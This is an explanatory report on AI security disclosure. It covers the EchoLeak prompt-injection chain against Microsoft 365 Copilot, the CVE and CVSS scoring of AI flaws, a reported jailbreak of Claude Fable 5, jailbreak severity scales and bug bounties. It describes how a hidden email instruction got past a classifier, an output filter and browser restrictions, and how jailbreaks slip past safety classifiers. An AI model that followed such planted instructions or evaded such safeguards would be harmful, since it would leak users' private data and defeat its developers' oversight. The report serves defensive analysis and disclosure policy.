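He also describes EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its type on a major AI product. Willison (2025) was less impressed by its novelty. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment on the finders' report of the same title, he called it an extended variant of attacks that people had already found in a dozen products. All of these attacks need three things: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Unlike the earlier attacks,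 EchoLeak didn't require the user to click on a link or point the assistant to the attacker's document.

### The layers that failed

Microsoft had not relied on the model alone. Several protections surrounded it, and the attack got past each of them.

| Layer | Its purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep emails with hidden instructions away from the model | Passed the email as harmless |
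| Model | Carry out the user's request | Followed the email's instructions too |
| Output filter | Remove links to outside websites from replies | Missed some of them |
| Browser restrictions | Let the Copilot page load content only from approved sites | Data could still leave through an approved Microsoft service |
| Source references | Show the user which documents a reply drew on | Left out the email |

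The classifier, the model and the output filter all failed, but the user would still have had to click a link if the browser restrictions had not failed too.

Ravia partly blames the classifier's failure on its training data. Injected instructions can appear in any language, tone or subject, and good collections of real examples are scarce. He thinks detecting an email like this one is inherently difficult, though not impossible. His company sells this kind of protection, so it has an interest in saying that existing products fall short, but the bypass is evidence for his view.

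Several layers of defense are usually safer than one, but it's easy to overestimate how much safer. If four layers each independently stopped 90% of attacks, a single random attempt would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. Aim's researchers instead worked on one layer at a time, kept whatever got past it, and moved on to the next, so the difficulties added up instead of multiplying.

### From report to publication

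| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the CVE number |
| May | Microsoft completes the repair on its servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes the CVE record, and Aim publishes its findings |
| 10 July | The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds its own severity score |

Aim waited between 131 and 161 days before publishing, depending on when in January it sent the report, well beyond the 90 days that Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim disclosed the flaw only after Microsoft had dealt with it. Customers were unknowingly exposed for about four months, but as far as anyone knows, attackers were also unaware of the flaw.

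Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence of malicious use, and Ravia wrote that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected. Outsiders cannot verify this, because Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers and a victim would have seen little or nothing unusual. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, they mean that it worked on a product in commercial use.

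### Why the severity scores differ

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), and NVD gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the full record, lists both sets of ratings. The two bodies agreed that the attack was easy, worked over the internet, needed no account and caused a serious loss of confidentiality, but they disagreed on two other points.

Microsoft and NVD rated EchoLeak differently on two CVSS metrics. The first, scope, is whether a flaw in one component harms things outside that component's control. Microsoft decided that EchoLeak did, and NVD decided that it didn't. The second, integrity, is whether an attacker can alter data. Microsoft rated the loss of integrity as low, and NVD rated it as none. The record doesn't include reasons. Microsoft may have counted the mailbox and files as separate from Copilot, and the attacker's influence over Copilot's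 reply as a small loss of integrity.

A change of scope brings in a different formula. If L = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) is the combined loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, then

Impact = 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)¹⁵

Score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up

A high loss counts as 0.56 and a low one as 0.22, so Microsoft's ratings give L = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657 and an impact of 4.7. Exploitability is 3.9 in every row below.

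| Scope | Loss of integrity | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None (NVD) | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Unchanged | Low | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low (Microsoft) | 4.7 | 9.3 |

Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the gap and integrity for 0.7. Microsoft and NVD both rated the attack as needing no user interaction, which is debatable because a user had to ask Copilot something. Counting that question as user interaction would lower the score to 8.2 with Microsoft's other ratings and to 6.5, or medium severity, with NVD's. The scale predates assistants that read strangers' text while working for a user, and it doesn't settle whether such a question counts.

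The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the vulnerability with a different method, which gives no numerical score. CISA recorded no known exploitation, judged that the attack could be automated, and rated the technical impact "total", the higher of the method's two levels.

### What a repair on Microsoft's servers meant

Customers did not need to install anything. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, states that Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw and issued the CVE number only for transparency.

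A few years earlier, EchoLeak might not have received a CVE number. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) explains that a 2019 CVE rule allowed a number for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it. Cloud companies generally did not disclose the rest. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would number critical cloud flaws even when customers did not need to act. Newer CVE rules encouraged this by recommending a number for any vulnerability that could cause significant harm. EchoLeak's record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which marks flaws in products that exist only on a provider's servers.

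This kind of repair protects every customer at once, including those who never read security advisories, but it leaves them little to check. The record lists no affected version, and no customer can run the old Copilot to see whether the attack would have worked on them. According to Ravia, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack before the repair.

By contrast, GitLab, a platform for software projects, listed which versions an earlier prompt injection flaw affected and which releases fixed it, so an administrator could see whether an installation was vulnerable. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes the flaw, which let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, a kind of project note. The flaw's CVE record appeared in February 2025, four months before EchoLeak's, so EchoLeak wasn't the first prompt injection with a CVE number.

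Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also introduced options to keep outside email away from Copilot in some situations. This separates private data from an attacker's text, but Copilot then misses any useful information in those emails. Repairing the output filter or the browser restrictions takes much less away from users, but neither repair enables the model to distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's.

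### What qualifies for a number

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour should count only if it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. EchoLeak meets this definition easily because private data could leave the company.

Getting an email with hidden instructions past Microsoft's classifier would probably not have qualified for a CVE number by itself, because the rules normally exclude ways around detection that is inherently imperfect. The 2024 edition of the CVE Program's rules worded the exception differently, allowing a number when a product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. A researcher who had shown only the bypass would have had a much weaker case under either wording.

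It's less obvious why EchoLeak received one CVE number instead of several. Ravia describes its main chain as three distinct vulnerabilities, and Microsoft could presumably have repaired the output filter without changing the browser restrictions. The CVE rules recommend separate numbers for flaws that a developer can fix independently. They also recommend treating conditions that depend on each other as one vulnerability, and the data escaped without a click only when every layer failed. One number is easier for customers to follow, but it doesn't show how many repairs were necessary.

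The vendor usually gets the first chance to assign a number, and policies vary. OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't reserve numbers for problems on its own servers, so an identical flaw in ChatGPT might never appear in the catalogue. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 rules, which bar anyone from refusing a number solely because a product runs in the cloud. But OpenAI's wording allows for exceptions, and the rule on significant harm is only a recommendation. If a vendor declines to number a flaw that is already public, the 2024 rules refer the decision to a higher body in the CVE Program, which can have another organisation assign the number.

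### Flaws in models and flaws in products

The CVE record names Copilot rather than OpenAI's GPT-4, the model Copilot used when Aim tested it. This is consistent with the view of the CVE Program's working group on AI. According to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, and was drafting guidance on when to assign CVE numbers to AI vulnerabilities, including prompt injections.

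NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, argues that giving a vulnerability number to an individual model is usually a mistake because the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses the model. If someone copies a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, for example, NVIDIA blames the service for allowing unlimited queries or returning too much detail. The argument suits a company that publishes models, but EchoLeak supports it. GPT-4 followed the email's instructions, and the harm came from what Microsoft had connected to the model.

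The same reasoning explains why a jailbreak of a bare model usually gets no CVE number. A user who talks a chatbot into writing something its developer prohibits gains no access to anyone else's data and doesn't interrupt the service. The user has only defeated an imperfect safeguard. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks and sends them to a separate channel. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found a similar pattern across the industry, with prompt injection in scope in 71% of cases, jailbreaking in 27% and false statements by models in 17%. An output can still cause serious harm even if the failure that produced it gets no CVE number.

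Assigning CVE numbers only to products has another drawback. If many assistants share a model with the same weakness, users of the others won't learn of it from a record for one. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who works at the university institute that runs the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), points out that someone who finds a problem in one system rarely checks whether others share it. CERT/CC can check, then issue CVE numbers and public notes that reach all the affected companies. It treats a flaw in a model as a problem for everyone who builds on that model, even if each product ends up with its own number.

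The question remains open. Participants at a CVE Program forum in July 2026 found gaps in how the programme identifies products and assigns numbers, but *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (CVE Program, 2026) records no clear consensus on broader changes.

### Numbered cases in 2026

Microsoft has since reported more leaks in the same assistant. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, describes a command injection that let an outsider obtain information over a network. The description closely resembles EchoLeak's but doesn't specify whether the commands were instructions to the model. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another leak that required no action from customers.

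In August, Amazon assigned a vulnerability identifier to a flaw that could have a worse outcome. Its Strands Agents Tools let AI agents run programs, normally only after a person approves. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could bypass the approval step and run any Python code on the agent's computer. Developers had to install a new version, because the tools run on their own machines.

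Such cases are hard to count because they are filed under different categories. The catalogue has a category for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but Microsoft filed EchoLeak under injection in general and the June 2026 flaw under command injection, so a search for CWE-1427 alone would miss both. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* advises that instructions planted in third-party material may belong in a different category, since the underlying mistake may be trusting that material at all.

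### How well defences work

CVE records don't show how often an attack succeeds or how many attempts a defence stops. The best recent figures are still those for Jev, which resisted every ordinary injected command but not the endings that Liu and colleagues found by search. Those endings had a 43% success rate, but they changed answers rather than stealing data, so the figure is not an estimate for an assistant like Copilot.

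The gap between the two results still matters to anyone reading a developer's claim about a defence. A test with a fixed list of known injections measures protection against people who reuse that list, but Aim's researchers kept changing their attack until it worked.

Even a very low success rate can be too high for email, because an attacker can easily send many messages. If each message has a 0.1% chance of working and an attacker sends one to each of 2,000 employees, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Limiting what the assistant can read and where it can send data reduces the damage a successful message can do.

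## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak, a suspension and a new classifier

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model with exceptional computer-security skills and strong safeguards to keep the public from using those skills in attacks. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards. Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

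Jailbreaks like this one, which get past a model's safeguards, rarely receive CVE numbers, and CVSS wasn't designed to score them. Anthropic and the government therefore had no common scale for judging how serious the finding was. Most of the public record comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the finding was minor.

### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic considers this model better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the public version. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work.

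| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

The order of 12 June took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended everyone's access to both. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

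According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. OpenAI, by contrast, had 90 days to deal with the repeated-word failure before Nasr and colleagues published. The government acted on the Fable 5 finding first, and Anthropic worked on the repair while the model was offline.

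### What Amazon found, and why the government acted

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon seems to have published nothing about the finding. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* cites an editor's note on Amazon's cloud-computing blog, but the note states only that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke its customers' access to the two models.

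The rest comes from press reports. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal article that identified Amazon's researchers as the source of the jailbreak and said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials were involved. IBTimes UK reports that calls to Washington came directly before the order, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. A Politico source suggested that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

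Lutnick's letter invoked national security powers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, but the department doesn't appear to have published a technical explanation. Anthropic complained at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Amodei told senior officials in several calls that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and had not defeated Fable 5's safeguards as a whole.

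Anthropic showed a copy of the report to at least one outside expert, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who said that Anthropic was not paying her. Willison (2026) reports this and quotes an assessment that the prompts worked because they were requests for defensive help. On that view, Anthropic could not remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

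### Four kinds of security request

Security work is hard to filter because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills, which people call "dual use". For example, both search a company's code for vulnerabilities, defenders to fix them and attackers to break in.

Fable 5's main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. In a second post, Anthropic listed the four categories that it trains them to distinguish:

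| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a client's network to test it | Block, until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
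| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Vulnerability finding appears in two of these categories. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, and to let it find the rest, since defenders benefit from fixing them. But a request to check code for flaws may look the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a leading expert would notice. The classifiers have to rely on the wording of the request and the start of the model's answer.

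Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company made such monitoring affordable. A first stage that needs little computation checks the model's internal activations during every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which examines both the user's messages and the model's replies. The system adds about 1% to computing costs. Fable 5's classifiers may use the same design.

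### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1, and a user finds a way to disguise requests that lowers any score by 0.30. One version of the classifier blocks requests that score 0.50 or more. Another has a safety margin and blocks requests that score 0.20 or more.

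| Request | Normal score | Disguised score | Disguised request, blocking from 0.50 | Disguised request, blocking from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a simple flaw | 0.40 | 0.10 | Answered | Answered |
| Find a flaw that only top experts could find | 0.70 | 0.40 | Answered | Blocked |
| Build a chain of exploits | 0.95 | 0.65 | Blocked | Blocked |

The margin stops the disguise from getting the user an expert-level vulnerability. The disguise still gets an answer to the simple request, but the first version would have answered that anyway. A real disguise wouldn't lower every score by the same amount, but a jailbreak would still have to move a dangerous request all the way across the margin before the model would answer it.

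The margin also blocks many harmless requests. Suppose 99,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests arrive each day. A blocking threshold of 0.50 stops 1% of the harmless ones (990) and misses 5% of the harmful ones (50). A threshold of 0.20 stops 5% of the harmless ones (4,950) and misses 1% of the harmful ones (10). The margin catches 40 more harmful requests a day but blocks another 3,960 harmless ones, or 99 for each additional harmful request caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request could do.

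### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by the kinds of request they get answered. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one, but not to anything clearly harmful. In the example, the disguise is a minor jailbreak of the classifier that blocks at 0.20 and above.

A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do something dangerous, but only one specific thing. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker who needs several kinds of help would have to find a separate jailbreak for each.

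A universal jailbreak is a single technique that lets a user elicit a whole class of harmful behaviour, including many different kinds of forbidden help. The similarly named "universal triggers" described by Wallace and colleagues caused the same error on many different inputs.

Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, as minor, and knew of no universal one. It also wrote that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. An attacker still has to find a prompt that works, and Anthropic's stated aim is to make that slow and costly.

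### Was the finding serious?

Anthropic's main evidence is its tests on other models. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Kimi K2.7 is an open model, so Moonshot can't withdraw downloaded copies.

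If these results are right, the Amazon researchers obtained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere. Techzine agreed in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing little about the details.

But the tests covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Recognising a known flaw in a given piece of code can be much easier than finding it in a large program, and Anthropic doesn't say in its post how much code the weaker models received or how many attempts they needed. A technique that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, where its extra skill would matter. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but doesn't describe testing it on harder code.

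Officials may have been more concerned about the underlying model than about Amazon's results. Techzine also mentions a claim that the US National Security Agency had Mythos break into classified systems within hours. Someone who believed that might see any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards as urgent, because the underlying model is the same. The government has not made this argument publicly, so it is only a possible reason.

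*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an article in AI Frontiers, argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous, and gives the shutdown of Fable 5 as its example. The general point is reasonable, because one well-chosen vulnerability can do a lot of damage. But the shutdown is weak support for it, because it shows that officials were alarmed, not that the jailbreak could have caused harm.

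The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest to a neutral judge in this case, although it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". This secondhand assessment concerns the safeguards in general, which could be very strong and still have had the weakness that Amazon found.

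### The claim by "Pliny the Liberator"

In a separate dispute before the suspension, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced shortly after Fable 5's release that he had jailbroken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic didn't consider this a real jailbreak. According to VPNCentral, the company had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards and obtained truly dangerous content.

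The two sides may have been describing different safeguards. Fable 5 is trained to decline some requests, and separate classifiers provide a second check. A prompt can get the model to answer a request it would normally decline without getting anything past the classifiers. Someone who counts every forbidden answer would call that a jailbreak, whereas Anthropic cares mainly about answers that would help an attacker. To settle the disagreement, an independent expert would need to see the outputs and assess them.

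Outside researchers have begun to compare different models' safeguards. On 29 July, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Estimating the cost avoids the question of whether a single forbidden answer counts as a jailbreak. AI Frontiers cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques.

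### The new classifier

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained an improved classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts it tested or the share that the old classifier blocked, so the size of the improvement is unknown. An attacker can also keep trying, although Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse afterwards and might notice a long run of blocked requests. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure. In its post, Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought highly of them.

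The fix resembles OpenAI's filter on repeated words, which stopped one exploit but left the memorised text in the model. Similarly, Fable 5 retains the ability to find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic wants it to keep doing so for defenders.

When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. This makes a false positive less disruptive, since the user still gets a reply, though from a less capable model. Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so someone whose request is blocked might still get the same result from it. That fits Anthropic's aim of withholding only what Fable 5 can do and other models can't, but the new classifier does little to address the concerns of anyone who thought the original results were dangerous in themselves.

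Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often, and nobody else appears to have published a measurement. Resilient Cyber reports that many security practitioners are frustrated. Its writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and it switched him to Opus 4.8. This one case doesn't show how common such blocks are or how they affect programmers, since he was asking about AI research.

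Anthropic promised to refine the cyber classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* later reported that the biology classifier was blocking many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

The company also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and share new safeguards for them to test independently. Officials could then test a reported bypass themselves before deciding whether to restrict a model.

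### The draft severity scale

On 30 June, Anthropic also proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity. It is drafting the scale with Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, including Amazon, whose researchers had reported the bypass. Anthropic published the first detailed version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in early July. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

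Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
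| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

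Capability gain depends on how much security expertise the model supplies. If it lists fifty possible vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker needs the skill to identify the real ones, so the score goes down. Ease of weaponisation concerns the attacker's skill with language models instead. A jailbreak might need a very experienced prompter and still produce work that impresses a security expert.

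The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the assessment ends there and the jailbreak is rated informational, no matter how easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level.

Assessors can raise that level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. This stops a company from using its discretion to play down an embarrassing result after scoring it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising a level: the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a critical vulnerability in widely used software; a fix is unlikely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known one.

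Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks, it would start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has opened a programme on HackerOne for reports about Fable 5.

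### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It affected Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. An attacker could run code on a server just by getting it to record a particular kind of text.

If someone had jailbroken a model just before then and got it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain would be well above zero, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it at the time. The assessor would therefore continue. The breadth score depends on what else the technique can do, and is zero if it works only on this vulnerability. The other two scores depend on how much effort the jailbreak takes and who knows about it.

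A narrow, difficult and secret jailbreak could therefore start at a fairly low level even if someone had used it to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in years. The power to raise the level matters in such cases. Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as an example of an output serious enough to justify a higher level.

If someone uses a jailbreak to get a present-day model to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every vulnerability scanner detects it. The scoring stops there, and the result is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have other ways to find the vulnerability.

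The same reasoning would apply to Amazon's finding. If eight other models could reproduce the exploit, and other models could find the vulnerabilities, the capability gain was zero or close to zero. The scale therefore incorporates the argument Anthropic made in its own defence. That argument may be right, but a government that rejects it would have little reason to accept a score based on it.

### Objections to the scale

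Because the baseline moves, jailbreak scores can fall even as attackers as a whole become more dangerous. If one company releases a model with strong attacking skills and weak safeguards, anyone can get those skills from it, so the score for a jailbreak that unlocks the same skills in a better-protected model drops towards zero. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but it makes the scale unsuitable for measuring how much danger AI models pose overall.

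The score also depends heavily on who measures the baseline. A company can't lower a completed score, but one that does its own scoring chooses which other models to test and how hard to try with them. A comparison generous to those models could reduce the capability gain to zero, and then nobody would score the other three axes. Resilient Cyber argues more broadly that software companies would face similar doubts if they ran the scoring system for their own vulnerabilities. Its author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, to take charge, but he is a founding member of OWASP's own AI scoring project, so he isn't neutral either. Techzine also criticised Anthropic for trying to write rules that its competitors may have to follow.

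Resilient Cyber also objects that the four axes leave out what the jailbroken model can access. The same jailbreak would get the same score in a customer-service chatbot as in an assistant that controls a company's servers, where it could do far more harm. The danger of EchoLeak also depended on what Copilot could access. Supporters of the scale could reply that a model's developer doesn't know where every customer has installed it. Each customer would then have to add that information, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most organisations never added it to their CVSS scores.

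Others see the scale as an improvement on earlier ways of judging jailbreaks. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the Spanish security expert Chema Alonso points out that many papers on jailbreaks judge a technique only by testing it on standard sets of forbidden prompts. A technique might get a model to answer 90% of those prompts without giving an attacker any new information. He expects the scale to make a jailbreak's real impact easier to understand.

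### Competing scales

Several other groups have developed ways to score AI flaws, and these measure different things. OWASP's project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, covers problems such as manipulated training data as well as jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses a formula based on how widely a jailbreak works:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × S + 0.3 × F)

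V is the share of tested companies whose models are affected, M is the share of tested models, S is the share of forbidden subjects the technique can be adapted to, and F measures how well the outputs fulfil the requests. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 companies' models, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average output quality of 80%. It scores 6.95 out of 10.

0DIN gives a higher score to a technique that works on every company's models because more companies have something to repair. Anthropic's scale doesn't measure this. The capability gain may even be lower if attackers can already get the same help from several companies' models. A company reading both scores for one jailbreak could reasonably conclude that it was widespread and gave attackers little they didn't already have.

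Anthropic's draft doesn't appear to have become a shared standard in its July form. Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a very similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that nobody has confirmed whether Anthropic helped write the framework.

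The Forum's framework has nearly the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Two axes cover what an attacker gains, and together they make up the severity rating. The other two cover how easily an attacker can find and use the technique, and they make up the likelihood rating. A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as a version with no safeguards. To score 3 for scope, a technique must work without a redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

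Capability gain has more influence in the Forum's framework than in Anthropic's draft. It limits how far the other factors can raise or lower the rating, so a jailbreak that adds little can't be rated high just because it is public and easy to use. The Forum says companies should handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings, and stresses that it may still be harmful. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

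## Bug bounties: what companies pay outsiders to find

Whether a company pays someone for finding a jailbreak depends on its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report specified kinds of flaw. The jailbreak's severity rating doesn't by itself determine payment. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but only through private programmes whose members promise secrecy.

### OpenAI's three programmes

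OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, with set payments for each vulnerability (Pringle, 2023). It paid up to $20,000 for security bugs in ChatGPT and its other systems, but researchers had to report problems with the model's behaviour through a separate, unpaid form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's reason, that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

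By March 2026, OpenAI's security bug bounty programme had paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 25 March, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm even if they aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). In July, it made a temporary bounty on biological risk ongoing.

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward | Open to |
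|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Conventional vulnerabilities in products and infrastructure | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
| Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other AI-specific abuse | $7,500 | The public |
| Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biological risk | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |

OpenAI has raised its security programme's top reward twice. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported the first rise, from $20,000 to $100,000, which came alongside other measures that the company described in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), from November, reported the second. The basic maximum stayed at $100,000, and new bonuses for thorough reports and regular contributors account for the other $72,000. Most critical flaws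 in ChatGPT and other core products can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses.

OpenAI's safety programme pays much less than its programme for conventional bugs, even though the flaws it covers can do similar damage. For example, an email that hijacks an assistant could leak the same private messages as a bug in a database. OpenAI's staff can move a report from one programme to the other, so a serious leak might still earn the higher reward.

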